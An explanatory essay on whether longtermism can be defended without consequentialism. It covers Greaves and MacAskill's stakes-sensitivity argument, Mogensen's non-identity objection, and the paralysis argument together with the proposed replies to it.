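# Longtermism Without Consequentialism: The Paralysis Argument and the Aggregation Debate at the Global Priorities Institute

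## Why does longtermism need an argument that non-consequentialists can accept?

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is often the most important thing people can do. The usual argument is that human beings could survive on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, in which case almost everyone who will ever live is yet to be born. Even a slight rise in the chance of a good future would therefore be worth more, in expectation, than most of what anyone can do for people alive today. This is a claim about which outcomes are better. Whether it settles what people ought to do depends on how much of morality is about outcomes, and many philosophers think only part of it is.

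Much of the debate on this point took place at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute for philosophy, economics and psychology that the University of Oxford hosted from 2018. Its mission was to work on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood. One such question is whether the case for longtermism works only for people who care about nothing but outcomes, and both GPI's staff and outside philosophers wrote papers on it for the institute's series. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its public statement.

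### From better outcomes to duties

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcomes are. A consequentialist with £100 to give away would give it to the charity where it does the most good. Non-consequentialism covers any view on which something else also matters. For example, a non-consequentialist might say that you should keep a promise to help a friend move house, even if a stranger would benefit slightly more from your help that afternoon.

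Deontology, the main kind of non-consequentialism at issue here, differs from consequentialism by including constraints and prerogatives. Constraints are moral reasons against a kind of act, and they can make such an act wrong even when it would have the best outcome. For example, you may not take £100 from a colleague's wallet to give to charity, however good the charity. Prerogatives are permissions to give your own interests and projects extra weight, so you may go to your daughter's school play even when the food bank is short of volunteers.

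The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) therefore defend two theses in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Their paper began as a GPI working paper and became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited for Oxford University Press. Axiological strong longtermism, the thesis about value, holds that in today's most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly late date, say a hundred years from now, and options are judged on the information available at the time of choice.

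The second half of that thesis follows from a difference in scale. Suppose the largest far-future benefit available without net near-term harm is *n* times the largest near-term benefit, *N*. An option whose total benefit falls short of the best by at most a fraction *ε* must produce at least (1 − *ε*)*nN*. At most *N* of that can come from the near future, so at least ((1 − *ε*)*n* − 1)*N* comes from the far future. With *n* = 10 and *ε* = 0.1, every option within 10% of the best does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future.

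A ratio of ten might come from an example in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021). By one estimate, a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. The paper puts the expected number of future people at 100 trillion, assuming only a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts another billion years at ten billion people a century. Cutting the risk by one in two million then equals saving 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. Saving a life with malaria bednets, the benchmark for near-term charity, costs about $4,000, ten times as much.

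A thesis about which options are best does not by itself establish what anyone has to do. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Her joy might outweigh the annoyance of ruined clothes, so wading in would have the best effects, but the passer-by may reasonably stay dry. Deontic strong longtermism is the further claim that in the most important decisions one *ought* to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. Consequentialists can move directly from the first thesis to this one, but anyone who believes in prerogatives or constraints can accept the first and reject the second.

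### The stakes-sensitivity argument

If the child is drowning, of course, the passer-by must wade in. The clothes cost the same as before, but now far more is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill build their bridge between the two theses out of this thought:

1. When enough value is at stake, no serious constraint applies and the personal cost is comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option. (This is the stakes-sensitivity principle.)
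2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option.

Add axiological strong longtermism, on which the near-best options are near-best for the far future, and deontic strong longtermism follows.

Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with cases where ordinary morality already makes exceptions to its usual rules. Few people accept Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and run serious risks, none of which morality normally demands.

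The clauses on constraints and prerogatives limit when the principle applies. Someone can believe that torture is always wrong, or that a parent may always save their own child, and still accept the principle, because in those cases one of its conditions fails. In the 2019 draft of the same paper, Greaves and MacAskill made a stronger claim, that very high stakes tend to outweigh constraints and prerogatives, so that one ought simply to do whatever is best. A deontologist who thinks that some rights hold however high the stakes has to reject that claim but can accept the later principle. Because the later principle is narrower, the second premise must now show that no serious constraint or prerogative stands against doing what is best.

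For some decisions this looks easy. A donor who has already set aside a sum for charity breaks no constraint by giving it to pandemic prevention instead of bednets, and loses little. Much the same is true of a choice between two altruistic careers. It is harder to say how large the charity budget should be, or how much a whole society should spend on its distant descendants. Greaves and MacAskill answer that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it. They also deny that good long-run effects could have justified the guillotine in revolutionary France. They think constraints that serious are close to absolute, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-run good without the atrocity. The paralysis argument is a more surprising threat to the second premise, because it implies that even a drive to the shops may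 fall under a constraint against harm.

### Mogensen's objection

In *Staking Our Future* (2019), Andreas Mogensen, also at GPI, accepted the claim about value but disputed the step from it to a claim about what we ought to do. He argued against the stronger principle put forward that year, beginning with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is stuck under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people judge that we ought to rescue him however many viewers are watching. Yet if each viewer's enjoyment has some value, a large enough audience can make the total value at stake arbitrarily large.

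Mogensen uses a chain of comparisons to answer the objection that saving Jones is the better outcome, so duty never requires the worse one. It would be better to relieve a large group of people from pain slightly milder than Jones's than to relieve Jones alone, better still to relieve a much larger group from slightly milder pain again, and so on down to a vast crowd whose football match is interrupted. If "better than" is transitive, the crowd's enjoyment is a better outcome than saving Jones. But he argues that "ought to be done rather than" need not be transitive, so we can still have a duty to save Jones.

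The narrower principle also implies that Jones must wait, because all three of its conditions hold in this case. Letting the match run fails to help Jones, but failing to help does not usually breach a constraint against harming, and the rescuer gives up nothing either way. To avoid this verdict, a defender would have to count Jones's need for rescue as a serious constraint, which considerably stretches the meaning of "constraint". Karri Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge From Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, also traces longtermism's trouble with such cases to this principle. Mogensen thought a different issue was decisive. Future people stand to gain or lose far more than an hour of football, and he found it absurd to save one identified patient instead of vaccinating a population when the vaccine would save millions.

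His main objection rests on the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. Who comes to exist depends on exactly when their parents conceive. A policy that affects all of society changes the timing of many conceptions, so within a few generations different people exist than would have otherwise. If we choose a policy that leaves the future poorer, the people living then cannot complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed under the other policy. It is therefore hard to say whom we have wronged.

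In Mogensen's example, Hiroko has an infection, and if she conceives now her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be sighted. Assume that blindness lowers well-being. Most people think she ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better, but he doubts that she has a duty to wait. She could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were to have a sighted child now. Mogensen concedes that these judgements do not prove that she may have the blind child instead of the sighted one, but they put the burden of explanation on anyone who says that she may not. He finds the available explanations inadequate. For instance, a duty to bring about the better outcome would also oblige her to have the sighted child rather than none.

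A longtermist will object that one child's sight is a small matter next to the whole future. Mogensen replies by imagining the choice repeated. If Hiroko may conceive without delay once, she may presumably do so each time she faces the same choice, and may resolve in advance to do so. The total loss of value grows without limit as the choices multiply, yet she never acquires a duty to delay. This step is open to doubt, because someone who thinks that stakes matter will say that a permission for one choice may not extend to a policy covering a million of them, much as people tolerate one car's exhaust fumes but regulate those of a city.

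### Reasons that permit without requiring

To explain how so much value could fail to create a duty, Mogensen borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's justifying strength and its requiring strength. Justifying strength is the power to make permissible what would otherwise be wrong, and requiring strength is the power to make alternatives wrong. For example, you may break a lunch date to attempt a rescue at great risk to your own life, so the reason to attempt it has great justifying strength. But you may also stay at home playing video games instead, so that reason has little requiring strength.

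On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the good lives an act would create make the outcome better and provide a reason that justifies the act but does not require it. The better the lives, the stronger the justification. Mogensen presents the view as plausible and worth scrutiny, and applies it to efforts that raise the average well-being of future people without much changing their number. The view also bears on preventing extinction, the other main longtermist project, but has different implications there.

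Preventing extinction allows people to live who otherwise never would. On the Non-Requiring View, their happiness can justify the expense but cannot make it a duty, just as a couple who know that any child of theirs would be happy may still decide against having one. The interest that people alive now have in staying alive can make it a duty. But if we count only those eight billion people, the asteroid system costs at least $5 million per life saved, far more than bednets. The case is stronger in an example about artificial intelligence. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion in grants could cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent, so that a £10,000 donation would save 10,000 lives in expectation, counting future people. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, the same donation saves 0.8 of a present life in expectation, against roughly four for the best near-term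 charities. With somewhat more favourable numbers there could be a duty to donate, but it would be owed to the present generation and would not depend on the long-run future.

Now suppose that there will be people in the future whatever we do, and that we could try to stop a repressive regime from ruling them permanently. If the same people would live either way, our help would make them better off, and the non-identity problem would not arise. But over centuries, almost nobody will be the same, so our choice again creates the better lives, and no duty follows. Mogensen considers an amended view with one large exception, on which lives not worth living do give us requiring reasons not to create them. Preventing a future of misery could then be obligatory, while turning a decent future into an excellent one would remain optional.

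Climate change, which Greaves and MacAskill raise as an objection, is probably the best reason to doubt this position. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet conceived, and any serious climate policy changes who those people are, yet governments plainly ought to act. Mogensen's view still allows some grounds for a duty, namely the interests of people already alive and the prevention of terrible lives. But it excludes much of the damage that makes the case for action so strong, because a great many people in a hotter and poorer world would still have lives worth living.

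Richard Yetter Chappell offers a different defense of the stakes-sensitivity principle. He responds to Charlotte Unruh, who argues in a chapter of the Oxford volume that the duty of beneficence is limited by its nature. She holds that we must help others often enough, but that we have latitude over whom we help and how, and no general duty to make things go best. Chappell tests this view against cases where helping requires no sacrifice. If someone is drowning and you could send a robot lifeguard by pressing a button within reach, it would be indecent not to press it because your chosen cause is music. If a second button would support the arts, and only one press can take effect, perhaps you may choose the arts over saving one life. But you plainly may not choose the arts if the first button would avert a genocide. Our latitude shrinks as the stakes grow, which is all the principle needs.

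Chappell's example does little to answer Mogensen, because the people in it already exist. His broader point is that a reason can be decisive for someone who deliberates well even if ignoring it would breach no duty, because good people want to act well and not merely do the minimum that morality requires. Unruh had anticipated this kind of argument, and replied that if helping the present and helping the future both go beyond duty, the future becomes one worthy cause among many. Chappell denies that this follows, since one of two optional acts can still have much stronger reasons behind it.

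Chappell and Mogensen disagree less here than they first appear to. Mogensen grants that Hiroko has more moral reason to wait, and even that there might be a sense in which she ought to wait without being obliged to. Deontic strong longtermism is a thesis about what one ought to do, so on Chappell's reading of "ought" it could be true even if there is no such duty. But the stronger conclusion of Greaves and colleagues, that we are morally required to take up longtermist work, would be false. A donor who picks bednets over asteroid defence would then do nothing wrong, though Chappell would still think the choice a poor one.

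## How does the paralysis argument reach its conclusion?

Mogensen's objection concerned how strongly morality requires us to benefit future people. The paralysis argument, which he and MacAskill set out at GPI in the same year, concerns the harm that ordinary acts incidentally cause. Almost anything a person does will eventually cause some deaths and prevent about as many. If killing someone is much worse than saving someone is good, the lives saved do not make up for the deaths. Anyone who believes in constraints against harm then seems obliged to do as little as possible.

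### Where the argument came from

The paralysis argument grew out of a problem for consequentialists. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of our acts. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), his premises are that many important acts change who comes to exist, that many trivial acts help to cause such changes, and that the effects then spread in ways nobody can trace. So if only outcomes matter, we seem to have almost no idea which acts are right.

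Consequentialists usually reply that we should judge acts by their expected value, the average of an act's possible results weighted by their probabilities. Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that in simple cases, unforeseeable effects add nothing to the expected difference between two options, so we can ignore them. She thinks the problem remains where we have specific reasons to suspect a systematic link between an act and its indirect effects. But a trip to the shops is a simple case, so its unforeseeable effects give a consequentialist no reason to stay home.

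This reply works only if a harm and an equal benefit cancel out, and most non-consequentialists deny that they do. Howard Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, used that denial to argue against constraints. He started from chaos theory, the study of systems in which a tiny change can make a large difference later. Even a hermit who does nothing but tend a garden makes millions of small movements in a lifetime. Some will almost certainly lead to deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and others will save about as many lives.

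Suppose that by staying alive you kill *N* people in this way and save *N* others. Counting yourself, you kill *N* to save *N* + 1. Nye argues that any constraint strong enough to forbid killing one person to save five also forbids this, so it would require us to waste away or kill ourselves. He concludes that there are no constraints on harming.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) gave a similar argument its present name in *The Paralysis Argument*, a GPI working paper. Their version relies on facts about human reproduction rather than on chaos theory. They consider chaos theory a distraction because sensitivity to small changes is not unique to chaotic systems, and because chaotic systems often keep a stable large-scale pattern even when their details change.

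Mogensen and MacAskill offer the argument as a *reductio*, which derives an absurd conclusion from a set of assumptions to show that the assumptions cannot all be true. They note a precedent for the conclusion in Jain ethics, where the ideal death is to sit motionless until one starves, harming no living thing, but they do not recommend the practice. In the abstract of the version published in *Philosophers' Imprint* in 2021, they write that constraints on doing harm entail, "absurdly", that we should try to do as little as possible. The word "absurdly" was not in the working paper's abstract. MacAskill also called the argument a reductio in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (2020). He recalled that an editor at one journal had asked why it was a reductio, since she accepted the conclusion. He and Mogensen think the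 most promising response is a life devoted to improving the long-run future.

### How a drive to the supermarket causes deaths

An identity-affecting action changes which people ever exist. The society-wide policies in Mogensen's objection do this, and a single car trip can too. The car slightly delays or speeds up the journeys of many other people, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, so a difference of a few milliseconds in timing is likely to change which one fertilises the egg.

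MacAskill and Mogensen estimate in a footnote that, if people have one child each on average, an act that affects 700,000 person-days has probably altered a conception. They infer that a single drive may not alter one but runs a significant risk of it. The 700,000 figure looks far too cautious. An 80-year life is about 29,000 days, so at one child per person there is roughly one conception every 29,000 person-days, or about 24 in 700,000. Wiblin and Harris, who assume two children per person, put the threshold at 7,500 person-days. MacAskill suggests in the interview that a day's shopping by car in London might change the schedules of tens of thousands of people. For 10,000 people, the lower rate of one conception per 29,000 person-days gives about a one-in-three chance of altering a conception that day. Small changes also carry over into later days, and a drive that slightly alters the rest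 of one person's life may be enough by itself.

A different child grows up and delays other people, which changes the timing of more conceptions, and each new person born as a result does the same. Wiblin and Harris estimate that after a century or two, practically everyone alive would not have existed if you had stayed at home.

Some of these new people will be bad drivers. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures that an average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and that three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so about one motorist in a hundred will be involved in a fatal crash. Once your drive has replaced 10,000 motorists with different ones, about 100 of the new motorists will have been in such crashes, and some of their victims would otherwise have lived to old age. But the 10,000 people who never came to exist would have had about as many fatal crashes,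 so your drive has also prevented about as many deaths. Both totals keep growing, and they think each could reach thousands or even millions.

You cannot know who any of these people are. You can be fairly confident that both groups will include some people, and you have no reason to expect one group to be larger than the other.

### The Dice of Fortuna

MacAskill and Mogensen compare this situation to a game with a pair of enchanted dice sealed in a box. You get $1 for shaking the box. If the dice total is below average, you also save someone's life; otherwise, you kill someone. They think that on standard non-consequentialist views you clearly ought to leave the box alone, because neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing someone. Driving to the supermarket is then wrong for the same reason, since getting groceries doesn't make up for that chance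 either.

The example has a small flaw, which is that a consequentialist would also refuse to play. With ordinary six-sided dice the average total is seven, and because an average result kills, you would kill someone in 21 cases out of 36. Wiblin and Harris describe a version that avoids this problem, in which an even number saves a life, an odd number kills someone and each shake pays $10. The chances are now equal, so a consequentialist would take the money, and only someone who thinks killing is worse than saving is good has a reason to refuse.

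The game also differs from the drive in that nobody dies or needs saving if you leave the box alone, whereas car crashes and narrow escapes still happen if you stay at home, just different ones. Refusing to play therefore does not settle whether it is better to stay at home, so the authors turn to the principles behind the refusal.

### Two asymmetries, and one that fails

The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing (DDA) holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm. On this view, it is worse to drown someone by pushing them into a lake than to walk past someone who is already drowning.

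The DDA does not fully explain the constraints its supporters want, as a case from Philippa Foot illustrates. In Rescue, you are driving to a beach to save five people from the incoming tide. The only route fast enough is a narrow path, and someone on it cannot get out of your way. Most people think you may not run that person over. The DDA explains part of this, since on the DDA killing one person is worse than letting another die. But Shelly Kagan pointed out that driving on would also actively benefit the five, not just avoid letting them die. To rule out driving on, we therefore also need to know how doing harm compares with doing good.

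The Harm-Benefit Asymmetry (HBA) fills this gap by holding that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide benefits of the same size. Unlike the DDA, which compares an action with an omission, the HBA compares two things you might actively do.

The remaining comparison is between doing good and allowing good to happen. If saving someone yourself were better than letting someone else save them, by as much as killing is worse than letting die, the extra credit for the lives your drive saves would balance the extra blame for the deaths it causes. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this idea with a case they call Medicine. You have the only vial of a drug and can use it to save one person. Somebody else could use it to save five people whom you cannot reach. You plainly ought to give it to them. Yet if the extra credit for doing good were as large as the extra blame for doing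 harm in Rescue, you would have stronger reason to save the one person yourself.

"The Paralysis Argument" also suggests that, other things being equal, benefiting people is no better than allowing them to benefit. Rhys Southan, in GPI's *Summary* of the paper, notes that this is not an official non-consequentialist position, though it is compatible with non-consequentialism and more intuitive than the alternative. The argument needs only the weaker claim that any bonus for doing good is smaller than the penalty for doing harm. The Medicine case rules out a bonus large enough to make saving one life yourself as good as allowing someone else to save five. It seems just as clear that you should let the other person act if they could save only two, which suggests that any bonus is small.

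### Applying the principles under uncertainty

The DDA and the HBA compare harms and benefits that actually happen, but nobody getting into a car knows what will happen. To apply these principles under uncertainty, MacAskill and Mogensen use a method from the philosopher Seth Lazar. You first rank the possible outcomes by how strongly your moral reasons favour them. The description of each outcome includes everything that matters morally, such as whether you killed someone or let them die. In Rescue, for instance, killing one person to save five ranks below letting the five die, even though more people survive if you kill the one.

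The method also requires measuring how far apart the outcomes are, because a ranking alone cannot be averaged. You then weight each outcome by its probability and choose the act with the best average. This is an ordinary expected value calculation applied to a ranking that already respects constraints, so a believer in constraints cannot object that it treats killing and letting die alike.

Suppose that Ann is deciding whether to drive to the supermarket or sit still at home, and that a stranger may die young many years from now.

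1. Ann has no more reason to expect the death if she drives than if she stays.
2. If she drives and the death follows from it, she will have done harm. If she stays and it happens, she will only have allowed harm. By the DDA, the possibility counts against driving.
3. The unpredictable event may instead be a benefit, such as a stranger's escape from an early death. But it is no better to bring this about than to allow it, so the possibility does not count equally in favour of driving.
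4. The same is true of every other unpredictable effect. Together they give Ann a reason to stay at home.

The second step assumes that sitting still counts as allowing the future to unfold, which some critics dispute. Neither step uses the HBA, which explains the refusal to shake the box, where not shaking it affects nobody. Ann's choice depends instead on the DDA and the verdict in Medicine.

These steps give Ann a reason not to act, but some foreseeable benefit might still outweigh it. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that everyday benefits can, because the unforeseeable effects involve far more people. Greater good deeds face the same problem. If you save a child's life, you are indirectly responsible for everything that child and their descendants go on to do. Nye makes a similar point about a career spent earning money for effective charities. It might save hundreds or thousands of people,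 but over all of later history it would cause many more deaths than that and accidentally prevent about as many as it causes.

### A worked example

A simple calculation, which is not in either paper, brings the pieces together. Suppose that an act causes *n* deaths and averts *n* deaths in expectation. A death you cause counts *k* times as much as a death you allow. A death you allow, a life you save and a rescue you allow each count 1. Then:

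- Acting scores *n* − *kn*, which equals −(*k* − 1)*n*.
- Staying still scores *n* − *n*, which equals 0, because you merely allow the deaths and the rescues that occur.

With *k* = 5 and *n* = 100, acting scores −400. The act is permissible only if its foreseeable benefits are worth more than saving 400 lives, and a week's groceries are not worth that much. Five is a modest value for *k*, since anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five needs a value above five. The problem remains with a much weaker asymmetry. If *k* is only 1.1, the act's benefits must make up for 10 lives when *n* is 100, and for 100,000 lives when *n* is a million.

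The result disappears if *k* = 1, because causing a death is then no worse than allowing one, but this gives up the DDA and the HBA. It also disappears if the lives you save count *k* times as well, since acting then scores *kn* − *kn* = 0, but this gives the wrong answer in Medicine. Giving the lives you save a smaller extra weight reduces the problem without removing it. If a life you save counts twice as much as one you allow someone else to save, acting still scores −300.

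### What the conclusion requires

The argument's exact conclusion is that you must ensure, as far as you can, that the effects of your conduct are things you allow to happen and not things you make happen. "Do as little as possible" states this only loosely, because you can allow things to happen while being active. Most people, for example, lead busy lives while allowing children in poor countries to die of preventable diseases. MacAskill and Mogensen also imagine someone sealed off from the rest of the world, who could be as active as they liked without disturbing anyone. But to get there, this person would have to buy a bomb shelter in Utah, travel to it and stock it, and each of those steps would affect the outside world.

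## Can a non-consequentialist avoid paralysis?

A non-consequentialist who wants to keep both asymmetries and still permit everyday acts such as shopping has to find another fault in the argument. MacAskill and Mogensen consider six candidates and reject them all, and other philosophers have since proposed more. Most of the proposals try to show that the accidental deaths of strangers, perhaps generations from now, are not the kind of harm that constraints forbid.

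### Effects that nobody can foresee

Lenman held that people should ordinarily disregard any effect that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. He thought this suited non-consequentialists especially well, since they care less about producing good long-term results than about living decently with the people around them.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no sensible definition of "foreseeable" makes the distinction important enough. If an effect is foreseeable only when you could know that it will follow, you may fire a gun into a foggy park, because you cannot know that anyone is there. Another definition counts an effect as foreseeable when its probability passes some fixed threshold. In a case they call Button, pressing a button gives you a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. If you then learn that it would kill a million people,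 with the same probability, you should clearly think again, although the probability is still below the threshold. The size of the harm matters as well as its probability, and the paralysis argument already accounts for both.

This is a good answer to anyone who relies on a threshold. A threshold would not help much anyway because, as Nye points out, merely staying alive makes it overwhelmingly likely that you will cause some deaths. But Button does not address another version of Lenman's idea. Although you can foresee that your drive will lead to deaths, you have no reason to think it puts any particular person in more danger than staying at home would.

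### Other people's choices and obscure causes

Most of the deaths a drive causes happen through someone else's conduct, such as a motorist's carelessness. Warren Quinn suggested that the DDA should not cover harms that are remote from what we do and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a thought experiment called Arms Trader. A brutal dictatorship wants to buy weapons from you, and you know it will use them to murder civilians. If you refuse, a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale. You should still refuse, and the DDA seems to explain why, since selling the weapons would make you an active party to the killings. So people can do harm through the choices of others.

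The case shows only that you are sometimes responsible for harm that results from another person's choice. The arms trader knows what the weapons are for, and we could explain the duty to refuse as a duty not to be complicit in murder. A driver who delays a stranger for two seconds is not complicit in anything. Still, an exemption for other people's choices would not cover some accidental deaths, because a person who exists as a result of your drive may unknowingly pass on a fatal infection.

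The length of the causal chain might matter instead. On Fiona Woollard's theory, you do harm only if every link between your behaviour and the harm meets certain conditions. A link usually qualifies if it is a fact about something that happened, and often fails if it is a fact about something that did not. If a chain has a thousand links, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of qualifying, the chance that they all qualify is about one in 23,000. You then seem very unlikely to do harm to anyone far in the future.

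MacAskill and Mogensen describe a Mystery Box to show that this reasoning must go wrong. An illusionist invites you to press a button on a box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. He does not know how they work, but he tells you that when they stop, the person in the middle of the front row will be dead. If you press the button and she dies, you have killed her, however convoluted the machinery. MacAskill and Mogensen do not say whether the error lies in Woollard's conditions or in the estimate of how likely the links are to meet them.

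In Mystery Box, however, you know who will die, whereas the driver doesn't. Nye addresses this difference with a case in which a dictator will shoot five innocent people unless you either shoot one other innocent person yourself or press a button. The button picks four people from a database of everyone in the world and sends robots to kill them. If constraints protected only identifiable victims, you ought to press the button. Nye plausibly calls this a ridiculous reason for killing three more people.

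Some critics of the paralysis argument compare delaying a stranger by driving to unknowingly cutting off a bank robber in traffic. The robbery happens a few minutes late and goes a little differently, so in a sense you caused that particular robbery, but you did not harm the bank's staff. Even if you had known about the plan, you would have had no reason to keep out of the robber's way. Similarly, the stranger you delayed was going to have a child anyway, and you only changed which one.

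The comparison works as long as the same people suffer much the same harm either way. It is less convincing if the delay means the robber shoots a customer who would otherwise have left the bank. The paralysis argument depends on victims like that customer, such as people killed in crashes with motorists who would not otherwise have existed.

### Acts that raise nobody's risk

The surviving version of Lenman's idea was that, for any particular person, your driving is no more dangerous than your staying at home. Philosophers call an act *ex ante* Pareto optimal if, judged by people's prospects beforehand, it is at least as good for everyone as any alternative and better for someone. Leaving aside its foreseeable effects on other people, the drive seems to qualify, because you get your groceries and everyone else's prospects stay the same. Nobody could reasonably have objected in advance, so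 perhaps the constraint does not apply.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject this proposal because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town is considering an ambulance with an on-board computer that prevents the driver from braking for a pedestrian whenever running that person over would save more patients on board. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents and the ambulance would kill one pedestrian and save five patients. Each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being its victim and a 5 in 10,000 chance of being saved, so everyone's prospects improve. Yet most people would say it is wrong for the town to use it. One explanation is that the computer stands in for a human driver, who would not be allowed to run anyone over. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that the ambulance seems just as objectionable in a world where the law requires every vehicle to drive itself, so that nobody thinks of the computer as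 a substitute for a person.

Charlotte Unruh, who also argued for latitude in whom we help, has since developed a more careful version of the proposal in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). She suggests that when our behaviour raises nobody's risk, judged beforehand, we have no more reason to avoid doing harm than to avoid allowing it. In the earlier calculation, *k* then falls to 1, so the deaths that the drive causes and prevents cancel out, and only the groceries affect whether you should go. The constraint still applies in full when an act increases someone's risk, as when you drive at the person on the path in Rescue. D'Alessandro calls this the correct response to the paralysis argument in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*.

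Unruh's restriction gives the right answer in several of the other cases. The button that sends out robots slightly raises the risk to everyone on Earth, so the constraint applies. The Dice of Fortuna also differ from the drive, because if the dice save only people already in danger, shaking the box exposes everyone else to a new risk of death and offers them nothing in return.

The ambulance case is harder because the answer depends on how we count risks. The ambulance lowers each resident's overall risk of dying but raises their risk of being run over, so a defender of Unruh's view can condemn it only by counting the second risk separately. The remote effects of a drive pass the test either way, because they change neither risk. But any drive slightly endangers pedestrians along the route, so the restriction presumably has to apply to each effect separately, or almost no drive would qualify.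 With that adjustment, Unruh's reply seems the best of those available, because it keeps constraints in the cases that made people believe in them and explains why a trip to the shops is different.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

On the account of harm behind the non-identity problem, an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. Your drive then can't harm anyone whose existence depends on it, unless perhaps their life is not worth living. Since everyone alive will eventually be someone whose existence depends on the drive, the number of people it can harm is limited, and foreseeable benefits might outweigh the harm after all.

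MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many deontologists reject this account of harm. It also has trouble with Arms Trader, where the civilians would have died anyway. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, finds the account less plausible than a rival that compares how someone fares at different times. MacAskill and Mogensen also expect that hundreds or thousands of years will pass before everyone affected by an act owes their existence to it. Until then, people who exist because of the act can injure others who would have existed anyway.

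Wiblin and Harris's estimate of a century or two suggests that the limit arrives sooner than MacAskill and Mogensen expect, but probably not soon enough. If your drive has replaced a million motorists by the time the limit takes effect, the earlier accident figures imply about 10,000 fatal crashes among them, and many of the victims would have existed anyway. A week's shopping can't make up for those deaths if causing a death counts for noticeably more than allowing one. The objection helps more when someone's work foreseeably saves thousands of lives, because the harm they cause no longer grows without end.

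### Can staying still do harm?

Staying still avoids doing harm only if it counts as merely allowing harm, and sometimes it doesn't. In a case from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate if you stay where you are. If you stayed still, you would be killing her, and you could not justify it on the grounds that it would save five other people.

Bennett's general theory would make this kind of result common. It starts from the weakest fact about your behaviour that is enough to explain an outcome. You made the outcome happen if that fact rules out most of the ways you could have moved, and you allowed it if the fact rules out only a few. A death explained by the fact that someone did not call an ambulance is one she allowed, because she could have moved in many other ways without calling one. But if an outcome depends on her keeping perfectly still, she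 made it happen, because stillness rules out nearly every way she could have moved. If the future depends on exactly how you behave, on Bennett's theory you make it happen whether you drive or sit at home, so the DDA gives you no reason to prefer sitting.

MacAskill and Mogensen answer that you might make a whole history happen without making any single event in it happen. Suppose that staying still leads to three events, and that every alternative leads to exactly two of them, with each event following from two-thirds of the alternatives. All three happen together only if you stay still, but each would probably have happened anyway. This may be true of events in the near future, but it does not fit the distant future as they describe it, where almost any change in behaviour leads to different people. Hardly any of the alternatives would lead to the birth of a particular person who will be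 born in 300 years if you stay still, so on Bennett's theory you would still make that birth happen.

Their better answer is that Bennett's theory is wrong about stillness. In one example, Henry is lying in a sealed room, and if he does not move, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. If Henry daydreams while the dust settles, he seems to let Bill die rather than kill him. In Quinn's version, Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people only if he keeps it still. Most of us would allow Henry to stay still, however much effort it takes, although killing one person to save five is normally wrong. The earthquake case may be different because your own body is crushing the victim.

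MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they do not know exactly why the earthquake case is special and are "not totally confident" that their argument requires immobility. But they suspect that if it doesn't, it requires something nearly as unattractive, such as giving in to every impulse and never planning or intending anything. That seems right, so unless Bennett's theory is correct, disputing whether the argument requires immobility is unlikely to show that ordinary life is permissible.

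### Constraints on intended harm only

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell reports David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints should cover only harms we intend, either as a goal or as a means to one. Someone who drives to the supermarket doesn't intend to cause a crash in the next century, so the constraints would not cover that harm. This is a form of the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm caused as a side effect more leniently than intended harm. Harmful side effects would still count against an act, but equal benefits could offset them.

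Nye had already argued against such a view in 2014. If the constraint covers only intended deaths, a surgeon may take a healthy person's organs to save five patients, since the surgeon needs only the organs and would be glad if the donor survived. Broadening the constraint to cover any intended effect on a victim's body that proves harmful would forbid the surgery, but it would still permit running over the person on the path in Rescue, who is merely in the way.

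Nye then combines the two cases. You can save five patients either by taking one person's organs or by delivering a drug, which requires driving over four people stuck in the road. On the broader view, you ought to drive over the four. Nye calls it "preposterously narcissistic" to kill three more people in order to have better intentions.

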